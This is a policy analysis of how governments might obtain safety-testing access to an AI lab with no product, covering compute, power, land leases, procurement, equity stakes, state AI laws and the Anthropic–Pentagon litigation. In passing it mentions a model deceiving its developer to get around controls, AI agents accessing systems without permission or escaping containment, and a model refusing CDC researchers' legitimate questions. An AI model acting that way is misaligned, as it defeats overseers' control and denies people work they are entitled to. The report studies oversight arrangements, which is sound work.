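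The Genesis Mission shows that a government can sign agreements with labs that sell nothing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Periodic Labs and Project Prometheus alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not SSI. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2025, aims to build AI that can run physical experiments. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos helps run, is working on AI for engineering and manufacturing. Neither seems to have been selling a product when it signed.

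These agreements are about using AI for science. The programme has since added a consortium that helps members find partners and sign agreements, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). But there is no public sign that partners must let anyone test their own models for danger.

The department could add such a condition without much new paperwork. In the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, a funding agreement leaves the details of working with the national laboratories, including who owns inventions, to a separate project agreement, where a clause on testing would fit. NIST, which houses the American testing body, also joined the mission in August 2026, but to work on subjects such as quantum science, biotechnology and materials, as Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST, DOE Office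 of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*. It will do part of that work through centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

### Public computers for smaller labs

The National AI Research Resource is meant for people who can't afford chips. The National Science Foundation is now setting up a centre to widen access to it (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). Nvidia's original pledge to the resource's pilot, for researchers across the United States, was less than 1% of what it reportedly put into SSI two and a half years later.

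Britain plans to increase its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would use about 100 megawatts, so the national programme would be roughly the size of what SSI might buy today with $5 billion.

For a lab that has raised only $20 million, 280 chips for a year would be a very large gift. Such a lab probably has no model worth testing yet, but in return the state could, for example, ask it to promise testers access to any future model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to train. The state would lose a few million dollars on a research grant if the lab failed, but if it became the next SSI, testers would already have a right to see its models.

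The lab would have to make that promise in a binding contract that would survive a sale of the company. Otherwise it could take the chips while it was short of money and drop the promise once it had plenty. It is already too late for this exchange to work with SSI.

### Why power is different

SSI expects its tenfold increase within 12 months, so it presumably already has a site with enough electricity. Another tenfold increase would take it to about a gigawatt, and few places have that much power to spare. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, said in early 2026 that the developers of about 140 planned data centres wanted a total of about 50 gigawatts, which is more than the country's peak demand of about 45.

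Waiting for power is expensive. Suppose a lab has bought $5 billion of chips that will be out of date in five years. Each month the chips sit unused costs the lab about $83 million, 11 times what access cost in the example. A state that got the lab connected to power a month sooner could ask for a lot in return.

A state can also withhold electricity more easily than help against spies, because a lab that doesn't get the electricity just has to wait. The lab therefore has more reason to believe it will get the electricity only if it accepts the tests.

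The lab has other ways to get electricity, which limits the value of the state's help. It can rent space from a company that already has a connection, put gas turbines next to its data center or build in another country. If the state's help would save the lab six months compared with waiting for a grid connection, but renting would save five, the state's help gains the lab only one month.

### The conditions in Executive Order 14141

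The United States came close to trading federal land for safety tests. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). According to its entry in the AI policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order told agencies to find federal land suitable for AI data centres and clean power plants, ask companies for proposals and lease them the land. The Defense and Energy departments were each supposed to find at least three sites.

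The leases would have required a company using a site to follow security standards, including for its model weights, and to cooperate in evaluating its models for risks to national security. The company would also have had to bring enough new clean power for its data centre.

Unlike the access window in Executive Order 14409, these conditions came with the use of federal land and didn't depend on a launch. A lab that trained its models on a federal site would have owed the government an evaluation even if it never planned to release anything. Of the American policies so far, this was probably the best fit for a lab like SSI.

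President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. No company appears to have signed a lease in the six months the order was in force, so nobody found out whether the offer would work. The White House complained that the order burdened data centres with climate and diversity requirements. The revocation also ended the evaluation condition, though the administration doesn't seem to have objected to it in particular.

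The conditions might also have put companies off, because in early 2025 a developer could still build on private land without them. SSI, which had raised only $1 billion by then, didn't need a site of that size.

### What governments ask for now

Trump's order keeps the offer without the safety tests. It directs the commerce secretary to launch an initiative to support "Qualifying Projects" financially, and this support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). A data centre can qualify if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its backers commit at least $500 million. SSI's next computer could well be large enough to qualify.

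The Energy Department has offered developers land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. It mainly wants to know whether they can pay for the buildings, find the power and keep the site secure. It doesn't appear to ask for access to their models.

At another federal site, the government may also control the electricity. OpenAI plans to use a data centre that an arm of the Japanese investor SoftBank is developing at a former uranium plant in southern Ohio. A new $33 billion gas plant, which Japan has pledged to pay for, will supply the power, and the Commerce Department will control that supply, according to Axios. The department, which houses CAISSI, would therefore have a say in whether one of the largest AI data centres gets its electricity. OpenAI already lets CAISSI test its models, so a testing condition in Ohio would change little for the company, but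 it would matter more to a later tenant that had refused testing.

In Britain's AI Growth Zones, the government promises data centres quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections. By early 2026 it had named five zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Lanarkshire and north and south Wales. It has also promised them cheaper electricity from 2027, with a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre running all year would save about £21 million, well above the cost of access in the example.

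In return, the British government asks mainly for investment, and for sites that can get at least 500 megawatts by 2030. It also wants jobs and other benefits for the local area. As in the American programmes, it doesn't appear to ask what models the companies will train in the zones.

### Can a place in the queue depend on tests?

A government can attach a testing condition to land it owns much more easily than to a place in the queue for a grid connection, because it can set the terms of its own leases. Utilities and regional grid operators control most American grid connections, and federal law forbids utilities from giving any customer an undue preference.

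Some preferences are allowed if they help the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the federal energy regulator to consider faster reviews for large users that agree to switch off when power is short or that bring their own supply. Those users put less strain on the grid. Letting officials test a model for hacking skills doesn't help the grid, so a company that lost its place in the queue to a lab that did so would have good reason to sue.

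The condition also has to apply to the lab that uses the data centre. In Ohio, SoftBank's developer builds the data centre and OpenAI uses it. SSI would probably be a tenant too, so it might never sign anything with the government. The state could require the developer to refuse space for very large training runs unless the lab has a testing agreement, which would leave smaller tenants unaffected.

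A lab needs electricity every day, so the state could keep its leverage after the data centre opened. But cutting off the power would also hurt the developer and its lenders, even if only the lab had broken its promise. Banks would charge more for a loan, or might not lend at all, if a dispute over testing could shut the building down. It would be better to make a discount on electricity conditional on testing. A lab in Scotland that turned testers away could then lose a discount worth £21 million a year but keep its computers running.

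Giving a lab priority for a grid connection delays other projects. Suppose ten data centres, each needing 100 megawatts, are waiting for a grid that can connect two a year. The last will be connected in the fifth year. If the state moves it to the front because its owner accepted safety tests, but builds no extra power lines, it gains four years and four of the others each wait a year longer.

If a government gives an AI lab priority for a grid connection, the people who wait longer may have nothing to do with AI. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some new housing in west London might have to wait until 2035 for an electricity connection, partly because data centres had taken the capacity. A government would find it hard to justify a delay like that to families by pointing to the safety tests it got in return.

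AI companies would complain too. If only SSI got priority for accepting tests, OpenAI and Anthropic could point out that they had accepted tests for years and got nothing in return. If every lab that accepted tests got priority, none would gain much advantage over the others, and all of them would move ahead of factories and housing estates.

Supplying a lab with electricity does less harm to others where there is power to spare. Scottish wind farms often have to shut down because the cables to England are full, and a data centre nearby could use some of that power without pushing anyone else back. A testing condition on the Scottish discount would therefore be easier to defend than one on a connection in west London. But it would be harder for SSI to meet, because the strictest security plans cut a lab's research network off from the outside world, and SSI would have its staff in Palo Alto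 and Tel Aviv and its chips in Lanarkshire.

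## What can a government buy from, or invest in, a lab with no product?

A government agency normally pays a company for goods or services it can check on delivery. SSI has nothing to deliver, so a state that wants to become its customer or part-owner has to pay for something that comes before a product.

| Form | American legal basis | What the state gets | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation | Reports, data and some rights to inventions | As the lab does the work |
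| "Other transaction" | 10 U.S.C. §§ 4021 and 4022 | Research or a prototype | Usually at agreed milestones |
| Promise to buy | Special laws, such as the Project BioShield Act of 2004 | The finished product, if there ever is one | Mostly on delivery |
| Shares | Particular spending laws, sometimes disputed | Part of the company | At once |

### Paying for research

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs most purchases by the U.S. government. Under Part 35, a research contractor usually promises its best efforts instead of a particular result, because nobody can specify a discovery in advance. The research has to be mainly for the government's benefit. If an agency only wants to encourage research in general, it should give a grant.

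An agency could buy safety tests through a research contract. The lab would supply a model and two engineers for a month, and the agency would pay for their time without requiring the lab to finish anything.

A government would have trouble paying the lab enough to cover the cost of access. In the earlier example, access cost the lab $7.4 million, but only $1 million of that was staff time. The rest was the risk of a leak, which wouldn't appear on an invoice. Many research contracts repay the contractor's costs and add a fixed fee, which by law can't exceed 15% of the estimated cost. Under such a contract, the lab would get at most $1.15 million. A fixed price could be higher, but an official would have to justify paying $7.4 million for $1 million of work.

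An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from most US federal procurement rules, including the limit on fees. Congress first allowed them for NASA in 1958, and the Department of War now uses them widely. Section 4022 of Title 10 covers prototypes, including proofs of concept. A company that does little defence work can qualify without paying part of the cost. If the department chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, the department can buy the finished version without a second competition.

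A prototype under section 4022 has to be useful to the military, which an unfinished research model may not be. Section 4021 covers research without a prototype, but the company should match the government's money where practicable. SSI could easily match a few million dollars. SSI and the government could then agree on a price that reflects the risk of a leak and make each round of tests a milestone.

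### What the Pentagon has bought

The Pentagon has used other transaction agreements to buy from AI developers that already had products. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reported three awards in July 2025, a month after a similar one to OpenAI. Each of the four was worth up to $200 million, and they would total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option. The Pentagon was buying widely available commercial technology to adapt for military work.

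Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement. The company would build prototypes fine-tuned on defence data and work with defence experts to anticipate hostile uses of AI. A government purchase can therefore include work that resembles safety testing.

$200 million would be about 2.5% of the money SSI has raised. That would more than cover the cost of access in the example, but SSI would have to earn it by building something the military wanted.

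### Buying medicines that don't exist yet

The United States has promised to buy products years before anyone had made them. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act and set aside $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to develop these medicines without a government customer. Setting the money aside allowed agencies to commit to buying them, since agencies normally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided.

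The first large contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian company, in November 2004. The Department of Health and Human Services promised $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department would pay on delivery, but VaxGen had to reach milestones along the way, including the start of a second-stage clinical trial.

In November 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may test and sell medicines, put the trial on hold because of doubts about the vaccine's stability. VaxGen missed its deadline, and the health department cancelled the contract in December without having bought any doses. Congress's auditors later criticised the department for signing the contract so early in the vaccine's development.

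The FDA is part of the health department, so one arm of the department had blocked another's purchase. The FDA's reviewers work under a separate law, apply the same standards to every company and don't manage the purchasing budget.

VaxGen's case also showed how hard it is for a small company to wait years for its first payment. In December 2006 Congress allowed the department to pay up to half of a contract's value at milestones before delivery.

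Pfizer could afford to wait for payment. In July 2020 the American government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, payable after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer took no American government money for development, although its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to "liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy", and Sutskever might well say the same about his own.

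The buyer was in a hurry, because President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election. In October the FDA nonetheless asked companies for about two months of safety data after the last dose, which made a vaccine before the election impossible. Its outside advisers discussed Pfizer's results in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner to authorise it that day or resign. The commissioner disputed this.

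### Would a promise to buy work for superintelligence?

A promise to buy is valuable when the company has few other customers. For example, almost nobody but a government wants millions of doses of anthrax vaccine. If SSI builds a safe superintelligence, it will have plenty of buyers, so a government's promise to buy adds very little.

The contract would also have to describe what the government was buying. The health department could count doses and set a shelf life, but nobody can write a comparable specification for superintelligence. There is also no equivalent of the FDA, since CAISI can find that a model is dangerous but can't stop its sale.

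Pfizer's terms would give testers no access until the end of the project. VaxGen's terms would suit them better, because each milestone could be a round of tests. The state should then pay for the access the lab gives, whatever the testers find. If it paid only for good results, the lab would have a reason to hide bad ones.

A promise like this could help a smaller lab that was struggling to raise money, because it could show investors the contract. But officials would have to sign early, when they knew least about the lab, and that was the mistake the auditors found in VaxGen's case.

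### Owning part of the lab

A government, like any investor, can buy shares in a company that has nothing to sell. The American government has no general power to buy shares, but it has recently done so with money that Congress provided for other kinds of support. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from a law that subsidises chip factories. Lawyers disagreed about whether that law allowed the purchase. In December the department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up whose lasers for chipmaking were still in development.

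Owning shares in a company doesn't automatically give a government access to its technology or internal information. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and no special rights to information. A state that wanted to test a lab's models would have to write testing rights into the investment agreement.

Britain has already invested in a lab that seems to have no product. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, a former head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, is trying to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. Its investors include Sovereign AI, a state fund that, according to Computer Weekly, has £500 million and began work in April 2026. The state-owned British Business Bank put $20 million into the same funding round, which raised $1.1 billion.

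The bank didn't say how much the fund invested. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the London law firm Travers Smith, puts the fund's usual investment at £1 million to £10 million, on commercial terms. If the fund invested £10 million, the two public bodies together supplied about 3% of the round.

There is no public sign that Ineffable had to give UK AISI access to its models in return. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* emphasises scientific breakthroughs and growing the company from Britain. Silver may have privately agreed to testing, but the government had little leverage to insist on it, because Sequoia, Nvidia and Google were also investing and the round would probably have gone ahead without public money.

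The fund has more influence over companies that few others want to back. Travers Smith notes that the fund also offers the government as an early customer, which can reassure other investors. A start-up trying to raise its first £5 million might accept a clause about testing future models in exchange for this support, as it might for public computing time. British ministers can buy shares under the Industrial Development Act 1982 and could make testing a standard condition of the fund's investments.

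### How Anthropic's customer turned on it

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the department could use Claude, not about safety tests. It began in the autumn of 2025, when the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

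- **24 February 2026:** The war secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for steering industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
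- **3 March:** Hegseth signed a formal determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, using powers under two laws.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. According to evidence that the government didn't rebut, the measures would have cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

### Two courts, two answers

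Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a hearing first. One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage such a system.

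She also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Officials kept working with the company after calling it an unacceptable risk, and talked to it about using Mythos, its new model with advanced cyber skills.

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it. On 25 September that court ruled 2–1 for the government, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that the manipulation need not have a bad motive. It was enough for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version.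 The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

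For now, Lin's order blocks the wider ban and the label under section 3252, but the label under the 2018 law stands. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the Department of War can tell its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

### What the dispute means for a lab with nothing to sell

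The surviving label would have almost no effect on SSI today, because it only keeps a company's products out of the department's supply chain. Accepting a contract would make SSI vulnerable to it.

Hegseth's wider ban would have been more dangerous to a lab like SSI, which has suppliers to lose even though it has no customers. Google has supplied SSI's chips and has one of the $200 million Pentagon awards, so a similar ban on SSI would have forced Google to choose between SSI and the Pentagon. Lin found no legal basis for the ban, but Anthropic waited 27 days for her first ruling. At the earlier estimate of $83 million a month for idle chips, a wait that long would cost SSI about $75 million.

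The Defense Production Act can reach companies that have never sold to the military, so avoiding government contracts doesn't fully protect a lab. It is unsettled whether the act could force a lab to hand over a model it doesn't sell.

Other developers have kept similar restrictions without a public fight. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording may differ from what Anthropic wanted. But a lab deciding whether to sign would have trouble predicting which restrictions it could safely ask for, and might reasonably conclude that its relations with the administration mattered as much as its contract.

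### A customer brings deadlines

A government customer could bring back the short-term commercial pressure that SSI was set up to avoid. A two-year prototype that took ten engineers would occupy a fifth of SSI's staff, and their managers would have to answer to an official with a delivery schedule. The work might also shift the lab's research towards what the military wanted.

SSI is reportedly already under some pressure from investors, but it can refuse a contract more easily than most start-ups because it doesn't need the money. A small lab that depended on one agency for half its income would find it much harder to refuse.

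How much pressure a contract puts on a lab depends on what the state buys. A contract for a prototype requires the lab to build something it had no plans to build, while a contract for tests requires only a few weeks of staff time. Pfizer's arrangement avoided interference during development because the buyer had no role until the end, but the same approach would not help testers who want to see unfinished models.

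A delivery date does have one advantage for testers, because it would tell them when to ask for access.

### Can a buyer judge what it is waiting for?

A buyer has good reasons to test what it buys. Before the military used a new version of Claude, the department and its cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. Testing bodies usually get less independence than this under voluntary agreements.

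But a military buyer wants to know whether a model will work, and it may want abilities that worry a safety tester. The terms that applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude already allowed offensive cyber operations. If SSI had a model that was unusually good at breaking into networks, CAISI might report that ability as a danger, while the Pentagon might want to use it.

Safeguards can cause the opposite disagreement. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court counted it in the government's favour that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A testing body might well advise a lab to make its model refuse more questions about diseases. If the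 lab did so, a buyer could cite the refusals as evidence that the model was unreliable.

Owning shares in a lab gives a government a financial reason to withhold bad test results. Suppose a state owned 5% of a lab worth $32 billion, a stake of $1.6 billion, and a bad test result would cut the lab's value by a fifth. Publishing the result would cost the state $320 million, or 32 times what CAISSI gets in a year. A serious accident could cost the country far more, so a careful government would still publish. But the loss on the shares would be immediate and visible, while the accident might never happen.

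Britain's stake in Ineffable is too small to be much of a financial motive. If the two public bodies hold about $33 million of shares, a 20% fall in value would cost them less than $7 million. Avoiding embarrassment may be a stronger motive, because ministers who have presented a company as a national success won't want to hear that its model is dangerous. UK AISI and Sovereign AI come under the same ministry.

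The conflict of interest could be worse in the United States. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also oversees CAISI, so if it bought a stake in an AI lab, one secretary would be responsible for both the investment and the tests. The FDA faced a similar conflict inside the health department and still stopped VaxGen's trial, but it had the legal power to refuse and a long record of using it. CAISI has neither, and contract terms separating the two roles could only partly make up for that.

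The conflict of interest is smallest when the state pays only for the tests. Officials then have no shares or other deliveries to protect, although they might still go easy on a lab that could decline to renew the contract.

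## What is regulatory goodwill worth to a lab that few rules reach?

A government can also reward a lab through the way it writes and applies the law. This regulatory goodwill has four main forms:

- legal protection, which makes a lab that accepts tests harder to sue if its model hurts someone
- exemption from state laws, which Congress can grant by passing a federal law that overrides them (pre-emption)
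- lighter enforcement, such as fewer investigations or smaller fines
- a hearing when officials write new rules

These favours are worth most to a company with customers in every state, and SSI has no customers. American laws on advanced AI also barely apply to it, mainly because it has no revenue.

### Who the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most advanced AI models, defined partly by the computing power used to train them. In California and Illinois, most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, compares the three laws.

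| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
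| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028, large developers only |

The computing threshold won't exempt SSI for long. By the earlier estimate, $5 billion would pay for about 45,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip did a million billion useful operations a second, together they would pass 10^26 operations in 26 days.

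A lab that sells nothing could train the largest model in the world and still be below the revenue threshold in California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The law doesn't define revenue, so interest on savings might count. SSI has raised about $8 billion. Even if it had spent none of that, it would earn only $320 million a year at 4% interest, which is below the threshold.

The law also counts the revenue of any company that controls the lab, so it would cover a secretive lab inside Google. Nvidia's revenue would count towards SSI's only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and nobody has reported that it does.

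### The few duties that reach SSI

California's law matters most to SSI, which has an office in Palo Alto and no known business in New York or Illinois. If SSI trains a model above the computing threshold, it will have to:

- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let employees who manage such risks report dangers to the authorities without retaliation
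- publish a short notice whenever it releases a new model

A lab with no customers could easily have one kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so SSI could fail to report such an incident without risking one.

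Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California's legislators evidently understood that a model can be dangerous before its release, but left out labs with little revenue.

The exemption could even continue after a release. Suppose SSI released a superintelligence in March 2031 after earning nothing in 2030. California would require a notice with facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. SSI wouldn't have to publish a summary of the risks, because the law would not count it as a large developer until 2032.

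The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would suit a secretive lab fairly well if it applied to one. A developer can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict the notes they take, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and doesn't have to test a model.

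The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Those duties apply to models on the European market, so they largely do not apply to a lab that releases nothing.

### Trading tests for legal relief

In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government on testing their models in return for relief from state laws on advanced AI. States were considering hundreds of AI bills at the time, so a company with users in all 50 states had good reason to want a single set of rules, while SSI, which had no users, had less.

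The government has since tried to give labs this relief, apparently without requiring them to accept tests. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. If these efforts succeed, a lab that refuses testing will be as free of state laws as one that accepts it, so the relief will give labs no reason to agree to testing.

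The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, comes closer to OpenAI's idea. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A suitable agreement with a federal agency would also meet the publication requirements, an option SSI might like because it publishes nothing.

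The protection would still be worth little to SSI before a release. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that its unreleased model will do $1 billion of damage for which a court would hold it liable. Complete protection is then worth $100,000 a year. If the lab later has millions of users and the chance rises to 1 in 100, protection is worth $10 million, more than the $7.4 million that access cost in the earlier example. Liability is also one of the few legal reasons SSI has to be careful, so a state that removed it in exchange for tests would make the lab less cautious.

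California considered a similar protection and dropped it. In 2025, Pillsbury, another law firm, described the original version of SB 813, under which private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify AI models. A certified developer could use its certificate as an "affirmative defense" to defeat lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct.

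Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will approve independent auditors. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer that hired an auditor, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court could probably have considered the audit anyway, so the clause adds very little protection. The law's definition of an auditor also doesn't mention government agencies, so a test by CAISSI might not count.

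A clause in SB 53 could do more for a lab with a testing agreement. The law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If SSI signed a binding agreement with CAISI that kept all test results secret, it might not have to tell California about an incident that came up during the tests. A non-binding memorandum, which is probably what the big developers signed, might not qualify. SSI can't be fined for staying silent, so it would gain almost nothing, while California would lose one of the few warnings it could expect from such a lab.

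### Leniency and a say in new rules

A promise of leniency only helps a company that might break a rule. SSI's most likely problem is the law against hacking. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and Ropes & Gray warns that a company could be liable when its AI agents access systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

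CAISI doesn't decide whom to prosecute, so it can't promise leniency. Section 5(c) of the order also says that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. Trading leniency for testing would be bad for the public too, because a lab that faces lighter penalties if an agent escapes has less reason to contain it.

A lab can get a say in new rules without accepting tests. SB 813 lets California consult start-ups as it writes its criteria for auditors and requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups.

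SSI has more reason to care about SB 53's definition of a large developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. SSI has raised $8 billion, which makes it well resourced by any ordinary standard. The legislature would still have to act, but this review seems the most likely way for SSI to lose its exemption in California.

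### Bills that would require testing

Whether a bill adds to the threat of compulsion for SSI depends largely on whether it counts computing power or revenue.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, so eight days of refusal would cost SSI more than access did in the example. Congress doesn't appear to have acted on the bill.

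The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the Californian bill, also describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor twice a year and give the auditor unredacted documents and access to staff. The testing body would license the auditors and could refer problems to the attorney general. If the final version defined large developers by revenue, as the states do, SSI would again be exempt.

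Dario Amodei went further in an essay that month. He called for compulsory tests of every model above a threshold of computing power, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to have the power to block releases that failed to meet the standards. That power doesn't threaten a lab with no releases planned, but a framework that Anthropic published with the essay would also give evaluators regular access to a developer's most capable models, which at SSI would be unreleased.

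OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois audit law. Companies that already let testers in lose little when a law makes their rivals do the same, so SSI can expect some of those companies to support rules that would cover it.

California has tried several times to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the final law left this out. Industry groups opposed another bill partly because they said AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". SB 813 will weaken that objection, since the state should have criteria for approving auditors by 2028. A voluntary scheme could therefore make compulsory audits more likely.

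The federal government has been moving away from compulsion. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 asked for 90 days of access to a model. The signed version asks for at most 30 days and, in section 3(c), disclaims compulsory licensing. That disclaimer wouldn't stop Congress from requiring tests, or a later president from replacing the order.

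Labs also can't easily tell what they would get for taking part. The voluntary framework drawn up under the order was still confidential on 9 September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged Trump to publish it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

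The accord describes four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

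Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

CNA (2026) reported that White House officials met the six companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how their controls will work. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

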